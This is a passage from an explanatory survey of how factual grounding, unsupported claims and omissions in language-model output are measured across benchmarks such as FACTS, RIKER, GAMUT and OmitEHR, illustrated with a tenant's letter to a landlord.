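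In the FACTS search results, the ranking of models changes depending on whether declined questions are counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 22% of the questions and got 90% of the rest right, the highest accuracy of any model on attempted questions. Of all the questions, it got 70% right and came sixth. Gemini 3 Pro, which declined only 4%, came first with 84% of all questions right, but fourth on the questions it attempted.

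### Contradictions and missing facts on FACTS Multimodal

Whether a benchmark counts missing facts also affects how models rank. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard mainly check for material the source doesn't support. For FACTS Multimodal, which has questions about images, people listed the relevant facts for each question and marked the essential ones. A judge model then passed a response only if it covered the essential facts and didn't contradict any listed fact, the image or common knowledge.

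One question asked for a description of a mural. The response included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white when it was black. Like the wrong floor in the tenant's letter, this is a contradiction about a peripheral detail.

| Model | No contradiction | Essential facts covered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
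| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |

Of the 15 models, GPT-5 mini was the least likely to contradict anything but ranked eighth for covering the essential facts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for coverage and sixth for avoiding contradictions. Scoring only contradictions would favour the GPT-5 models, and scoring only coverage would favour the Gemini models.

The coverage check is also lenient, because its cut-off is half the essential facts. A letter with two of the tenant's three core facts would pass, even if it left out the baby. Both checks also make mistakes. Measured against human verdicts, the judge's F1 score, averaged over the two possible verdicts, was 72% for coverage and 78% for contradictions.

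### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Benchmarks use requests that someone wrote or selected, while audits examine what a product gives its users. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with search results and link to web pages as sources. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported in November 2026 that the linked sources did not support one in nine of the claims in AI Overviews.

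*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) reports that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims it covers. The paper names omission as the main failure. This presumably means that the cited pages don't mention the claim, not that the overviews left out facts, because the check starts from claims in the overviews.

An unsupported claim in this audit may still have a source, if the search step found a page that supports it but the overview linked to a different one. Either way, a reader who follows the link won't find support for the claim.

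With so many claims, sampling error is small. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 0.2 points on either side of 11.0%. It would be somewhat wider after accounting for correlation between claims from the same overview. Errors by the checker could matter far more. A checker that caught 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 5% of supported ones would flag 11% of all claims if the true rate were 8%. If it wrongly flagged 10% of supported claims, it would flag 11% of all claims even if the true rate were 1.4%.

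The audit's 11% also can't be compared with GPT-5's 30% on FACTS Grounding, because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of responses. If errors were independent and 11% of claims were unsupported by their cited pages, 44% of overviews with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, as would 69% of those with ten. These shares would be lower if unsupported claims were concentrated in fewer overviews, but many more than 11% of overviews could still contain one.

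## How the amount and arrangement of supplied material affect grounding

A benchmark score describes how a model handles one fixed set of documents. The model's text may be more or less grounded if a user supplies more notes, or the same notes in a different order. With more material, the model can use supplied facts where it would otherwise guess, but it also has more to overlook or confuse.

### From two facts to fifty

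Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, varied the number of supplied facts. They built a dataset called WikiAtomic by taking 50 short factual sentences from each of 200 Wikipedia articles. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of the sentences on a topic, with the request "With this information, tell me about" that topic. An inference model checked whether the supplied sentences entailed each claim in the answer. Entailed claims counted as contextual knowledge and the rest as parametric knowledge, so the contextual share is a claim support rate. In one example, GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717 and added that the aircraft carries up to 117 passengers.

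| Supplied facts | Average of nine models | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 69% | 48% | 24% |
| 20 | 64% | 68% | 67% | 37% |
| 30 | 67% | 69% | 73% | 42% |
| 50 | 67% | 67% | 72% | 49% |

Across the nine models, all now long superseded, the average support rate rose until the context had about 30 facts and then stayed level, though GPT-4o's hardly changed. The biggest change came with the first few facts, when the number of unsupported claims fell sharply, though it never reached zero. No model used all the facts it received.

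Part of the rise may occur only because a longer context is more likely to contain something the model would have written anyway. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had probably seen it in training, and answers written without any context closely resembled the 50 facts on the five topics they checked. Four facts about the Boeing 717 don't support the figure of 117 passengers, for example, but a longer context that included the figure would, even if the answer stayed the same. An evaluator can measure this effect by scoring one answer written without context against each length of context. Any rise in that answer's support rate comes from the longer context alone.

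Tao and colleagues also checked the unsupported claims against Wikipedia. A larger share of them were true when the context was longer, but most of the increase had occurred by the time the context contained about ten facts.

Unlike Wikipedia, a tenant's notes are not in any model's training data. The study's closest test of such unseen material used a single recent topic, the university protests of April 2024. Without context, most models replied that they lacked information, but three answered confidently. Some models added facts of their own when given two facts, but they added little when given 50.

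### Facts near the end of the context

*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, examined which supplied facts a model uses. It added articles in Spanish and Danish and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.2, and the reasoning models o3 and Qwen3 235B. The study's contextual knowledge score is again the claim support rate.

To measure the effect of position, the team cut the context into segments, usually quarters. For an answer with claims $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the recall of segment $Q_q$ is

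$$\mathrm{CR}_q = \frac{1}{|Q_q|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[Q_q \text{ entails } S_i]$$

Here $|Q_q|$ is the number of sentences in the segment. The measure is close to a fact support rate for each part of the context, but the sum counts claims instead of facts, so it counts a fact twice if the answer states it twice.

Every model used the first quarter of the context most and the last quarter least, although the whole context was only 50 short sentences. An encyclopaedia article usually starts with its most important facts, so a model that picked facts by importance would produce the same pattern. To test this explanation, the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions. Recall shifted by only about 5%, which suggests that position itself matters and that, with these models, important details are better placed near the start of the context than near the end.

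Unsupported claims became more common towards the end of an answer, so a reader with little time is more likely to find them by checking the last lines first.

### Step-by-step reasoning and stricter prompts

In English, most models reached a support rate of 70% to 75% with enough context, but the two reasoning models reached only about 55%. Tao and colleagues suggest that longer, multi-step answers drift away from the input. The particular model may also matter, since o3 scored poorly on FACTS Grounding while other reasoning models did well.

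Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step had mixed effects. For Llama 3.2 90B with 50 English facts, the support rate was 70% with the usual prompt and 73% to 75% with step-by-step prompts. But the step-by-step answers were often less than half as long and covered far fewer of the supplied facts. Checking only whether the source supported each answer would have shown an improvement and missed the drop in coverage. The test capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, including the reasoning, so a higher cap might have reduced this drop.

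Two other instructions had opposite effects when used alone. Telling Llama 3.2 90B to use only the context raised its support rate from 70% to 76%, while telling it to draw evenly on all parts of the context lowered the rate to 62%. Using both instructions raised it to 79% and gave the most even recall. The combined prompt also raised support in meeting summaries from 83% to 91%, though a judge model rated those summaries slightly less relevant, plausibly because the prompt included an instruction not to omit details "even if they seem less relevant".

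The gain of six points from the restrictive instruction is surprisingly small, given that Tao and colleagues found in the 2024 study that a similar instruction left very little unsupported material. The difference may come partly from the checker, since the later study used a new one with a higher cut-off. The team validated the new checker on artificial answers that mixed ten supported sentences with five about unrelated topics, and its average score was within half a point of the right one. This test was easy, and it doesn't show how often the checker fails to recognize a paraphrase, or a claim that combines two supplied facts, as supported. Some of the remaining 24% may therefore have been supported.

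### Support and factual precision

Tao and colleagues also found that answers with more contextual knowledge had higher FActScores, meaning that Wikipedia supported more of their claims. They conclude that better grounding reduces hallucination. However, the experiment's design largely guarantees this correlation. The context also came from Wikipedia, so a claim that the context supports will nearly always pass a check against Wikipedia.

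If 60% of a model's unsupported claims happen to be true, an answer with a support rate of 50% would have a FActScore of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 80%. An answer with a support rate of 90% would have a FActScore of 96%, even though the model was no better at guessing. The same arithmetic applies to any accurate source, but closer grounding in a wrong source makes the answer less true.

### Long and crowded contexts

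Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested models with contexts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, using a benchmark called RIKER. A program first fills a database with invented facts, then generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Because the database contains every correct answer, scoring needs neither human labels nor a judge model.

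About half the questions concern one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Another 40% require facts from several documents, such as the number of leases a landlord has. The rest ask about people or details that the documents don't contain, and the only correct response is to say so. The table gives results at the three lengths, in order, for four of the eleven models that Roig tested at all of them:

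| Model | One document, correct | Several documents, correct | Missing information, answer invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 / 94.0 / 88.8% | 92.6 / 80.8 / 59.6% | 40.9 / 9.6 / 15.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2 / 89.4 / 80.5% | 85.5 / 61.3 / 52.4% | 28.4 / 40.0 / 36.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6 / 83.4 / 75.5% | 87.5 / 51.9 / 46.9% | 28.4 / 47.1 / 48.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6 / 91.4 / 47.3% | 86.6 / 69.1 / 19.6% | 10.2 / 22.9 / 78.6% |

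All eleven models were less accurate on answerable questions in the longest contexts than in the shortest. Accuracy fell by 2 to 46 points on questions about a single document and by at least 31 points on questions about several documents.

The trend in invented answers is less clear. Roig concludes that most models invent more as the context grows, but from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens the rate rose for four of the eleven models and fell for seven. The rates at 32,000 tokens are unreliable because they are based on only about eleven questions of this type. From 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, where there were more questions, the rate rose for nine of the eleven models, though often only slightly.

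Length may not be the main cause of the losses. The shortest context had 10 leases among 110 documents, and the longest had 60 among 637. To add up a landlord's rents in the longer contexts, a model had to find more leases, add more figures and distinguish more similar records. Some models also repeated themselves endlessly. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B hit its output limit on 13% of questions about several documents. A test of length alone would keep the relevant records fixed and add unrelated text.

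The ability to find facts in supplied material is separate from the ability to avoid inventing them. In a larger test at 128,000 tokens, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, GLM-4.5 found 97% of the facts and DeepSeek-V3.1 found 95%, but GLM-4.5 invented answers to 2% of the unanswerable questions and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 17%. All the models in the study have downloadable weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may perform better at these lengths.

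### Telling the model not to invent

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of forbidding invented answers in long contexts. They inserted made-up facts about the characters into text condensed from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, then asked four inexpensive models 30 questions. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some for an inference, and some for information that wasn't in the text. One prompt asked for the most logical answer. The other also told the model not to make anything up and to reply "Not mentioned" when the text had no answer.

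At its maximum length of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini invented less under the stricter prompt, and its faithfulness score rose from 73% to 90%. But the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%, and its inference score fell from 88% to 68%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the stricter prompt changed every score by 3 points or less.

In those quizzes, all the facts were in one paragraph. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text in nine different patterns. These are three of the patterns for GPT-5 mini:

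| Where the facts were | Prompt | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Standard | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Spread evenly | Stricter | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Mostly near the middle | Standard | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Mostly near the middle | Stricter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tightly clustered in the middle | Standard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tightly clustered in the middle | Stricter | 0% | 0% | 100% |

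A model that answered "Not mentioned" to all 30 questions would get exactly the scores in the last three rows. It would be useless even though it invented nothing. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore advise reading faithfulness only alongside the share of facts found.

The paper's explanation for the zeros is less convincing. It attributes them to "distributional collapse", a failure to handle scattered evidence, yet GPT-5 mini found every fact when the facts were spread evenly and none when they were close together. The evidence that any pattern matters is also weak. The prompt contained all 30 questions at once, so each row of the table describes a single response. The significance test compares ten correct answers in one response with ten wrong ones in another, as if the answers were independent. If the model had refused the whole quiz once, the result would be the same. Repeating each pattern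 with different facts and positions would show whether placement caused the difference.

### Material that cannot answer the question

To judge a refusal, an evaluator needs to know whether the material contains the answer. Google researchers introduced a test for this in *Sufficient Context* (2024), and Rashtchian and Juan describe it in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025). A context is sufficient if it has everything needed for a definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

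In their example, the question is which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means and why it occurs is relevant but insufficient.

A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro told the two apart at least 93% of the time on 115 examples labelled by experts. It did this without being given the correct answer, so a system can run the same check before it generates a response.

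The team then sorted models' answers into correct, abstaining and "hallucinated". They counted any wrong answer as hallucinated, whether or not the context supported it. The large models of the time usually answered well when the context was sufficient but often failed to abstain when it wasn't. Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that the added text made the model more confident. Questions for which a search finds too little may also be inherently harder, so the context may not explain the whole difference.

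Models sometimes answered correctly by combining a partial context with what they had learned in training, so abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict. The team got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. When answers must be grounded, though, the stricter rule is right, because a correct guess is still unsupported by the context.

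### Instructions to use only the supplied facts

When the context is false, following it and telling the truth require different answers. Tao and colleagues made false versions of 20 contexts by swapping names of people and places. The four non-reasoning models had support rates of 72% to 76% with true contexts and 65% to 69% with entirely false ones, so they mostly repeated the false statements. All six models had higher support rates when the true half of a mixed context came first, but a sample of 20 is too small to be sure of differences of a few points. The support rate also doesn't distinguish a model that corrected a false statement from one that ignored it, which a separate contradiction rate would do.

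In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (September 2026) studied the common instruction to answer "using only the provided facts". The study used 125 questions and facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored their answers by word-level F1, from 0 to 1.

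With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when asked to answer to the best of their knowledge and 0.035 when told to use only the facts provided. A model that follows the second instruction has nothing to base an answer on, so the low score is expected and doesn't suggest that the instruction harms a system that does supply facts.

A restrictive instruction can ruin a comparison if only one condition includes it. Canedo first gave the instruction only to the models that received facts, and the facts seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-step questions and by 0.338 on four-step questions. With the same instruction in both conditions, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147, although the four-step result rests on 12 questions and could be chance. Canedo retracted the earlier finding. Anyone who compares answers with and without context should keep the rest of the prompt identical.

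Canedo then supplied facts that belonged to a different question. When the prompt restricted the models to the supplied facts, F1 fell to 0.005. When it also allowed them to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.231, but nearly all of that came from questions they could answer without help, and they scored 0.006 on the rest. Questions about a tenant's notes are like the rest, because the model has no knowledge of its own to use if a search step fetches the wrong tenant's file.

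The study couldn't measure how much the instruction hurts performance when the facts are right, because the restrictive prompt also required a fixed answer format. The scoring program handled that format differently from free text, and changing the program's rules reversed the result.

### Facts lost in compression

Some systems compress a long context before the model uses it. A compressor model turns the text into a small set of vectors, and a decoder model reconstructs the text from them. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that larger compressors can preserve facts less well than smaller ones. The researchers trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, then tested them on passages with altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France.

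When the altered source was compressed four to one, answers matched it 84% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor and 74% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With Llama 3.2, the rate was 83% at 3 billion parameters and 71% at 90 billion. The larger compressors tended to replace the source's facts with more familiar ones, such as changing a white strawberry to a red one. They also changed relations, so that "Alice hit Bob" could become "Bob hit Alice".

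BLEU, the usual measure of reconstruction, did not detect this. It counts short runs of words that two texts share, and it rose from 0.94 to 0.97 for the same two Qwen3 models. One wrong word in a long passage barely changes the score, even when it changes a fact, such as "third" instead of "fourth" for the tenant's floor.

These results concern compressors trained for this purpose, and an ordinary model that reads the full notes may behave differently. But they do show why a checker should compare the final text with the original notes. If it used the reconstructed version, it would accept any error the compression introduced.

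### User profiles and chat histories

Assistants increasingly add material to the prompt that the user didn't supply, such as a profile or passages from old conversations. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects answers to factual questions. They paired 500 users' chat histories with general-knowledge questions on similar topics whose answers weren't in the histories. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, then answered half of these questions with each of four personalisation methods.

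Accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. In tests with passages retrieved from the history, accuracy fell for all three models as the prompt included more of it. The models seem to have known many of the answers, since accuracy rose to between 58% and 86% when a trained detector flagged a risk and the system removed the history's effect on the model's internal state. Removing that effect usually made answers to personal questions less accurate, because those did depend on the history.

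The low scores may partly reflect the prompts, which told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, even though neither contained the answer. A model that followed this instruction closely would have had to decline to answer, and the judge would have marked it wrong. The experiment therefore combines a misleading history with an instruction to rely on it, and an assistant that treats the history as background might do much better.

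Sun and colleagues also simulated lessons in which a larger model taught a smaller one. Correct answers fell by an average of 10.5% when the teacher was personalised. But the ordinary teachers were told to explain the answer step by step to a beginner, and the personalised ones to answer concisely from the history. This difference in teaching style could explain some or all of the drop, and the same kind of mismatch led Canedo to retract a result.

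When an assistant writes a letter from notes, the risk is that it uses a detail from the wrong record. If its memory contains the tenant's previous address on the third floor, it could easily put that floor in the letter. Whether this error is a contradiction depends on what the evaluator counts as context. The evaluator should therefore save everything the model received, including the memory, and mark which parts the user supplied for this request.

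### When more material helps

All the models in these experiments have successors. Canedo tested the most recent ones, while the WikiAtomic results come from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3. The exact rates are probably out of date, but the conditions that made added material useful are worth testing on any new model.

Supplied material helps most clearly when the model would otherwise have to guess. In *When Less is More*, supplying the original text raised F1 from 13% to 46% on questions about scientific papers. The material has to contain the answer, though. Canedo used questions from two collections. In one, the supplied facts included the answer to 76 of 82 questions, and the models scored 0.710 with the facts and 0.231 without them. In the other, the facts included the answer to only 16 of 43 questions, and the models scored 0.270 with them and 0.427 without. The restrictive instruction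 applied only when the models had facts, so it probably contributed to the lower score with facts in the second collection by stopping the models from using what they knew.

Irrelevant material does little harm in a short context if the relevant facts are also present. Canedo kept each prompt at 50 facts, always included those that led to the answer, and replaced the others with facts about an unrelated subject. F1 changed by only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. Increasing the number of facts to 200 had no measurable effect either. When a search step has limited space, missing a needed fact is therefore a much bigger risk than including a few useless ones. These results are for short answers. In a longer output such as a letter, the model can include useless facts, which leaves less space for the ones that matter.

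Material that resembles the right record but describes something else is probably more dangerous than unrelated material. RIKER's longer contexts contained more similar leases, and Sun and colleagues chose questions that resembled the users' histories, but neither study separated the effect of resemblance from other causes. A direct test would give a model the tenant's fifteen facts plus either fifteen about a neighbour's flat, with its own floor and heating dates, or fifteen about something unrelated. If resemblance is the problem, the contradiction rate should rise only when the neighbour's facts are added.

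## Measuring whether the most important facts are kept and emphasised

A score that weights all facts equally rewards a model for including useless ones, which take up space in the letter. The fuller letter's fact support rate of 80% would be the same if the model had mentioned the baby and left out the repainted hallway. Omitting a core fact also lowers the score less when the notes are longer. Leaving out the baby lowers it by 25 points when the tenant supplies four facts, but by less than 7 when the tenant supplies fifteen.

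Claim rates have the same weakness. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. One correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one wrong claim out of four, so both score 75%, although the second gets the main point wrong.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested factuality metrics on answers to 6,733 queries, changing each answer as little as possible so that it omitted or falsified key information. Existing metrics were insensitive to the changes, while metrics that took each claim's importance into account detected them more reliably.

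Such omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. To score omissions by importance, an evaluator first has to decide which facts are important.

### Marks from the user and rubrics from experts

The most direct way to find out which facts matter most is to ask the user, who knows what the text is for. The tenant could underline the mention of the baby in the notes or add an instruction to include it. But users don't always recognise their own strongest points. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without lawyers tend to bury important facts by telling their story in order, and that a survey of chief judges found this to be one of the most common failings of people who represent themselves. A tenant might not realise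 that a baby makes the repair more urgent.

The layout of the source material is a poor substitute for marking the important facts. In the hospital records that Lin and colleagues studied, neither a sentence's position (AUC 0.54) nor how often it recurred (AUC 0.51) predicted much better than chance whether a clinician's summary would reflect it.

Even when a fact has been marked as important, a checker has to work out whether the text includes it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a method that changes the fact in the source and measures how much the summary depends on it. The test used 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered the fact and the other omitted it. After an adjustment for paraphrases that keep the meaning, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62, so the method responded partly to wording.

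Experts can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, with a level of importance for each item. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, did this for GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photos, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each rubric has about 15 checks in three tiers: answer-critical, valuable and context. A judge model decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of checks with those four verdicts, the score for a tier is

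$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the three core facts in the tenant's notes are the answer-critical tier. The letter from the short context states all three, so it scores 1. The fuller letter from the long context states two and misses one, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it had mentioned the baby but given the wrong age, and the judge had called that a contradiction, the score would have been $(2-2)/(2+2)$, or 0. The formula penalises a contradiction more than an omission, whereas Kamelhar's score for fault reports never penalises a contradiction more than an unsupported claim.

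The overall GAMUT score gives the critical, valuable and context tiers fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a long list of minor checks can't outweigh a few critical ones. But which letter scores higher depends on the tier the evaluator chooses for the peripheral facts. On those facts alone, the first letter scores −1, because the only relevant fact it gives is the wrong floor, and the fuller letter scores 0.62. If the evaluator treats them as context and shares out the unused weight in proportion, the first letter scores 0.71 overall and the fuller letter 0.66. If the evaluator treats them as valuable instead, the first letter scores 0.33 and the fuller letter 0.65. Because this choice can reverse the ranking, the critical tier's score needs to be reported separately.

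These are some of the results for GAMUT, with the scores as percentages:

| Model | Overall score | Answer-critical score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 63.9% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 55.8% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 46.8% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7% | 12.3% | 50.7% | 11.5% |

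Claude Opus 4.8 missed more checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored slightly higher, because it contradicted fewer and did better on the critical ones. Of the 14 models tested, 12 scored higher on the critical tier than on either of the other two. Models lost some points because they failed to recognise what was in the photo. When the questions named their subject instead, the best score rose to 73.7%.

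Good rubrics take a lot of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted these, and an ordinary pool of annotators couldn't improve on the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them. Using Gemini to draft the rubrics also leaves some doubt about the ranking, because Gemini models got the two highest scores. Replacing the Gemini judge with Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same order, which suggests that the judge didn't favour its own answers, but the rubrics may still favour the kind of facts Gemini would include.

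### Agreement among reference answers

The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004, avoids asking anyone directly what is important. *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) describes the steps. Several people summarise the same document, and annotators split their summaries into content units, each expressing one piece of meaning. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. If a new summary contains $k$ units with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, its score is

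$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest weights}}$$

Suppose three people use the tenant's notes to write to the landlord. All three give the date of the failure and the deadline, two mention the baby, and one mentions the neighbour's heating. A letter with the date, the deadline and the neighbour's heating scores $(3+3+1)/(3+3+2)$, or 88%, despite omitting the baby. A letter that gives only the date scores 100%, because the denominator then contains only one unit too. The score measures how well a writer chose what to include, so evaluators have to measure coverage separately.

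People also disagree about what belongs in a summary. *Artemis* (2020) reports that the list of units keeps growing as more people contribute, and that finding and matching them is expensive. According to *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), the cost has led to several attempts to automate the work.

Ning and colleagues automated the idea by using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus as the reference writers. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models make it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Weighted precision is the share of the answer's total weight that belongs to correct claims. Weighted recall compares the weight of the correct claims with that of the whole reference set:

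$$R_w@\gamma = \min\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\text{weight of the answer's correct claims}}{\text{weight of all reference claims}},\ 1\right)$$

Because the references can contain padding, the parameter $\gamma$ sets the share of the reference weight an answer needs for full recall. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it needs only 80%. On 250 questions from the LongFact benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest weighted precision of nine models, 0.91, but the lowest recall, 0.25 at $\gamma = 1$. GPT-4-Turbo ranked first overall, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.45.

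The weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with ratings from two people on 50 questions. The reported p-value of 0.036 matches a correlation calculated across nine models. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The correlation also doesn't show that the weights helped, since testing that would require the same comparison with equal weights.

A more serious risk of using models as reference writers is that they may drop core facts themselves. If all three reference models left out the baby, it would not be in the reference set, and omitting it would not lower the score. Human references are safer, provided the writers know what the letter is for.

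### Importance ratings from a model

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had a judge model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If $r_k$ and $s_k$ are the two ratings of fact $f_k$, its importance is

$$\text{imp}(f_k) = \alpha\,\frac{r_k-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s_k-1}{4}$$

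and the importance-weighted recall is

$$\text{Rec}^w = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[f_k \text{ is covered}]}{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a fact with two ratings of 5 has a weight of 2. A fact with two ratings of 1 has a weight of 0, so omitting it has no effect. Under the judge's instructions, a fact has a salience of 5 if its absence would seriously harm the answer, which is close to the definition of a core fact.

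Weighting reverses the ranking of the tenant's two letters. If each core fact has a weight of 3 and each peripheral fact a weight of 1, the letter from the short context covers 9 of 10 points (90%). The fuller letter from the long context covers two core facts and ten peripheral ones, or 16 of 21 points (76%). Without weights, the fact support rate is 75% for the first letter and 80% for the second. The first letter scores higher whenever a core fact counts for more than about 1.3 times as much as a peripheral one, so the choice of 3 isn't critical here. It would matter more with longer notes. If the tenant supplied 100 peripheral facts, leaving out the baby would lower the weighted score by less than 3 percentage points.

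Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of open questions. With all facts weighted equally, the models covered 3% to 11% of the reference facts in biographies, 4% to 9% on a dataset called LongForm and 30% to 44% on LongFact. They conclude that models are better at precision than at recall. That holds for every model on the first two datasets, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

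When the researchers limited the reference set to the one or five most important facts, models covered these more reliably than the full set. This agrees with the GAMUT result and is mildly reassuring about core facts. In both studies, however, the models chose what to write from their own knowledge, rather than from a long set of notes in which someone else's core facts might look minor.

A model's ratings may also differ from the user's priorities. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked models and 18 experts to rate how important it was for summaries to answer various questions. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' best, with an average correlation of 0.53. The experts' average correlation with each other was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for discussion sections of astrophysics papers. When experts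 disagree that much, no single set of weights can be right for every reader.

### Past choices by clinicians

Clinicians have written summaries of patients' hospital stays for decades, and these summaries show what they considered important. Lin and colleagues used such summaries to build OmitEHR, a method published in November 2026 for finding omissions in AI-written summaries. They had GPT-5-mini label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 admissions by whether the clinician's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a small model to predict these labels. For a new AI-written summary, the small model picks the 100 sentences in the notes that a clinician would most probably have used, and a language model flags those the summary fails to cover as candidate omissions.

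Two clinicians reviewed candidates for 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which method had found each candidate. For each summary, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a system that had GPT-5-mini rate the importance of every sentence.

| Per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
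| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

Past choices were clearly a better guide than a model's ratings, and checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents. But of the OmitEHR omissions that at least one clinician confirmed, both confirmed only half, so the results still depended heavily on the reviewer. The review included no facts known to be unimportant, so it couldn't show how readily the clinicians accepted a candidate. They also saw a model's short explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them. Nobody searched the full records for further omissions, so the study doesn't show how many OmitEHR missed.

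The training labels are also broad, counting 36% of all sentences as important although the clinicians' summaries directly stated only 6%. A clinician's summary can leave out something important, and a model trained on many such summaries will learn to do the same. The main obstacle for the tenant is that few people have an archive of good letters to landlords, though a housing charity might.

### Finding the missing facts

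OmitEHR and the pyramid method start from a source document. GAMUT, *MAD-Fact* and *Beyond Precision* score answers to questions without a source text, so their developers had to assemble the reference facts from web pages, retrieved passages or other models' answers. An evaluator who has the tenant's notes can use the facts in them instead and keep the weights and formulas. This removes one large source of error, but a checker still has to decide which facts the letter covers.

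*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to measure how well a response covers the important facts when background texts are available. One splits the texts and the response into short statements and checks which statements in the response entail those in the texts. Another turns the content into questions, answers them from the texts and from the response, and compares the two sets of answers. The simplest gives a language model everything at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

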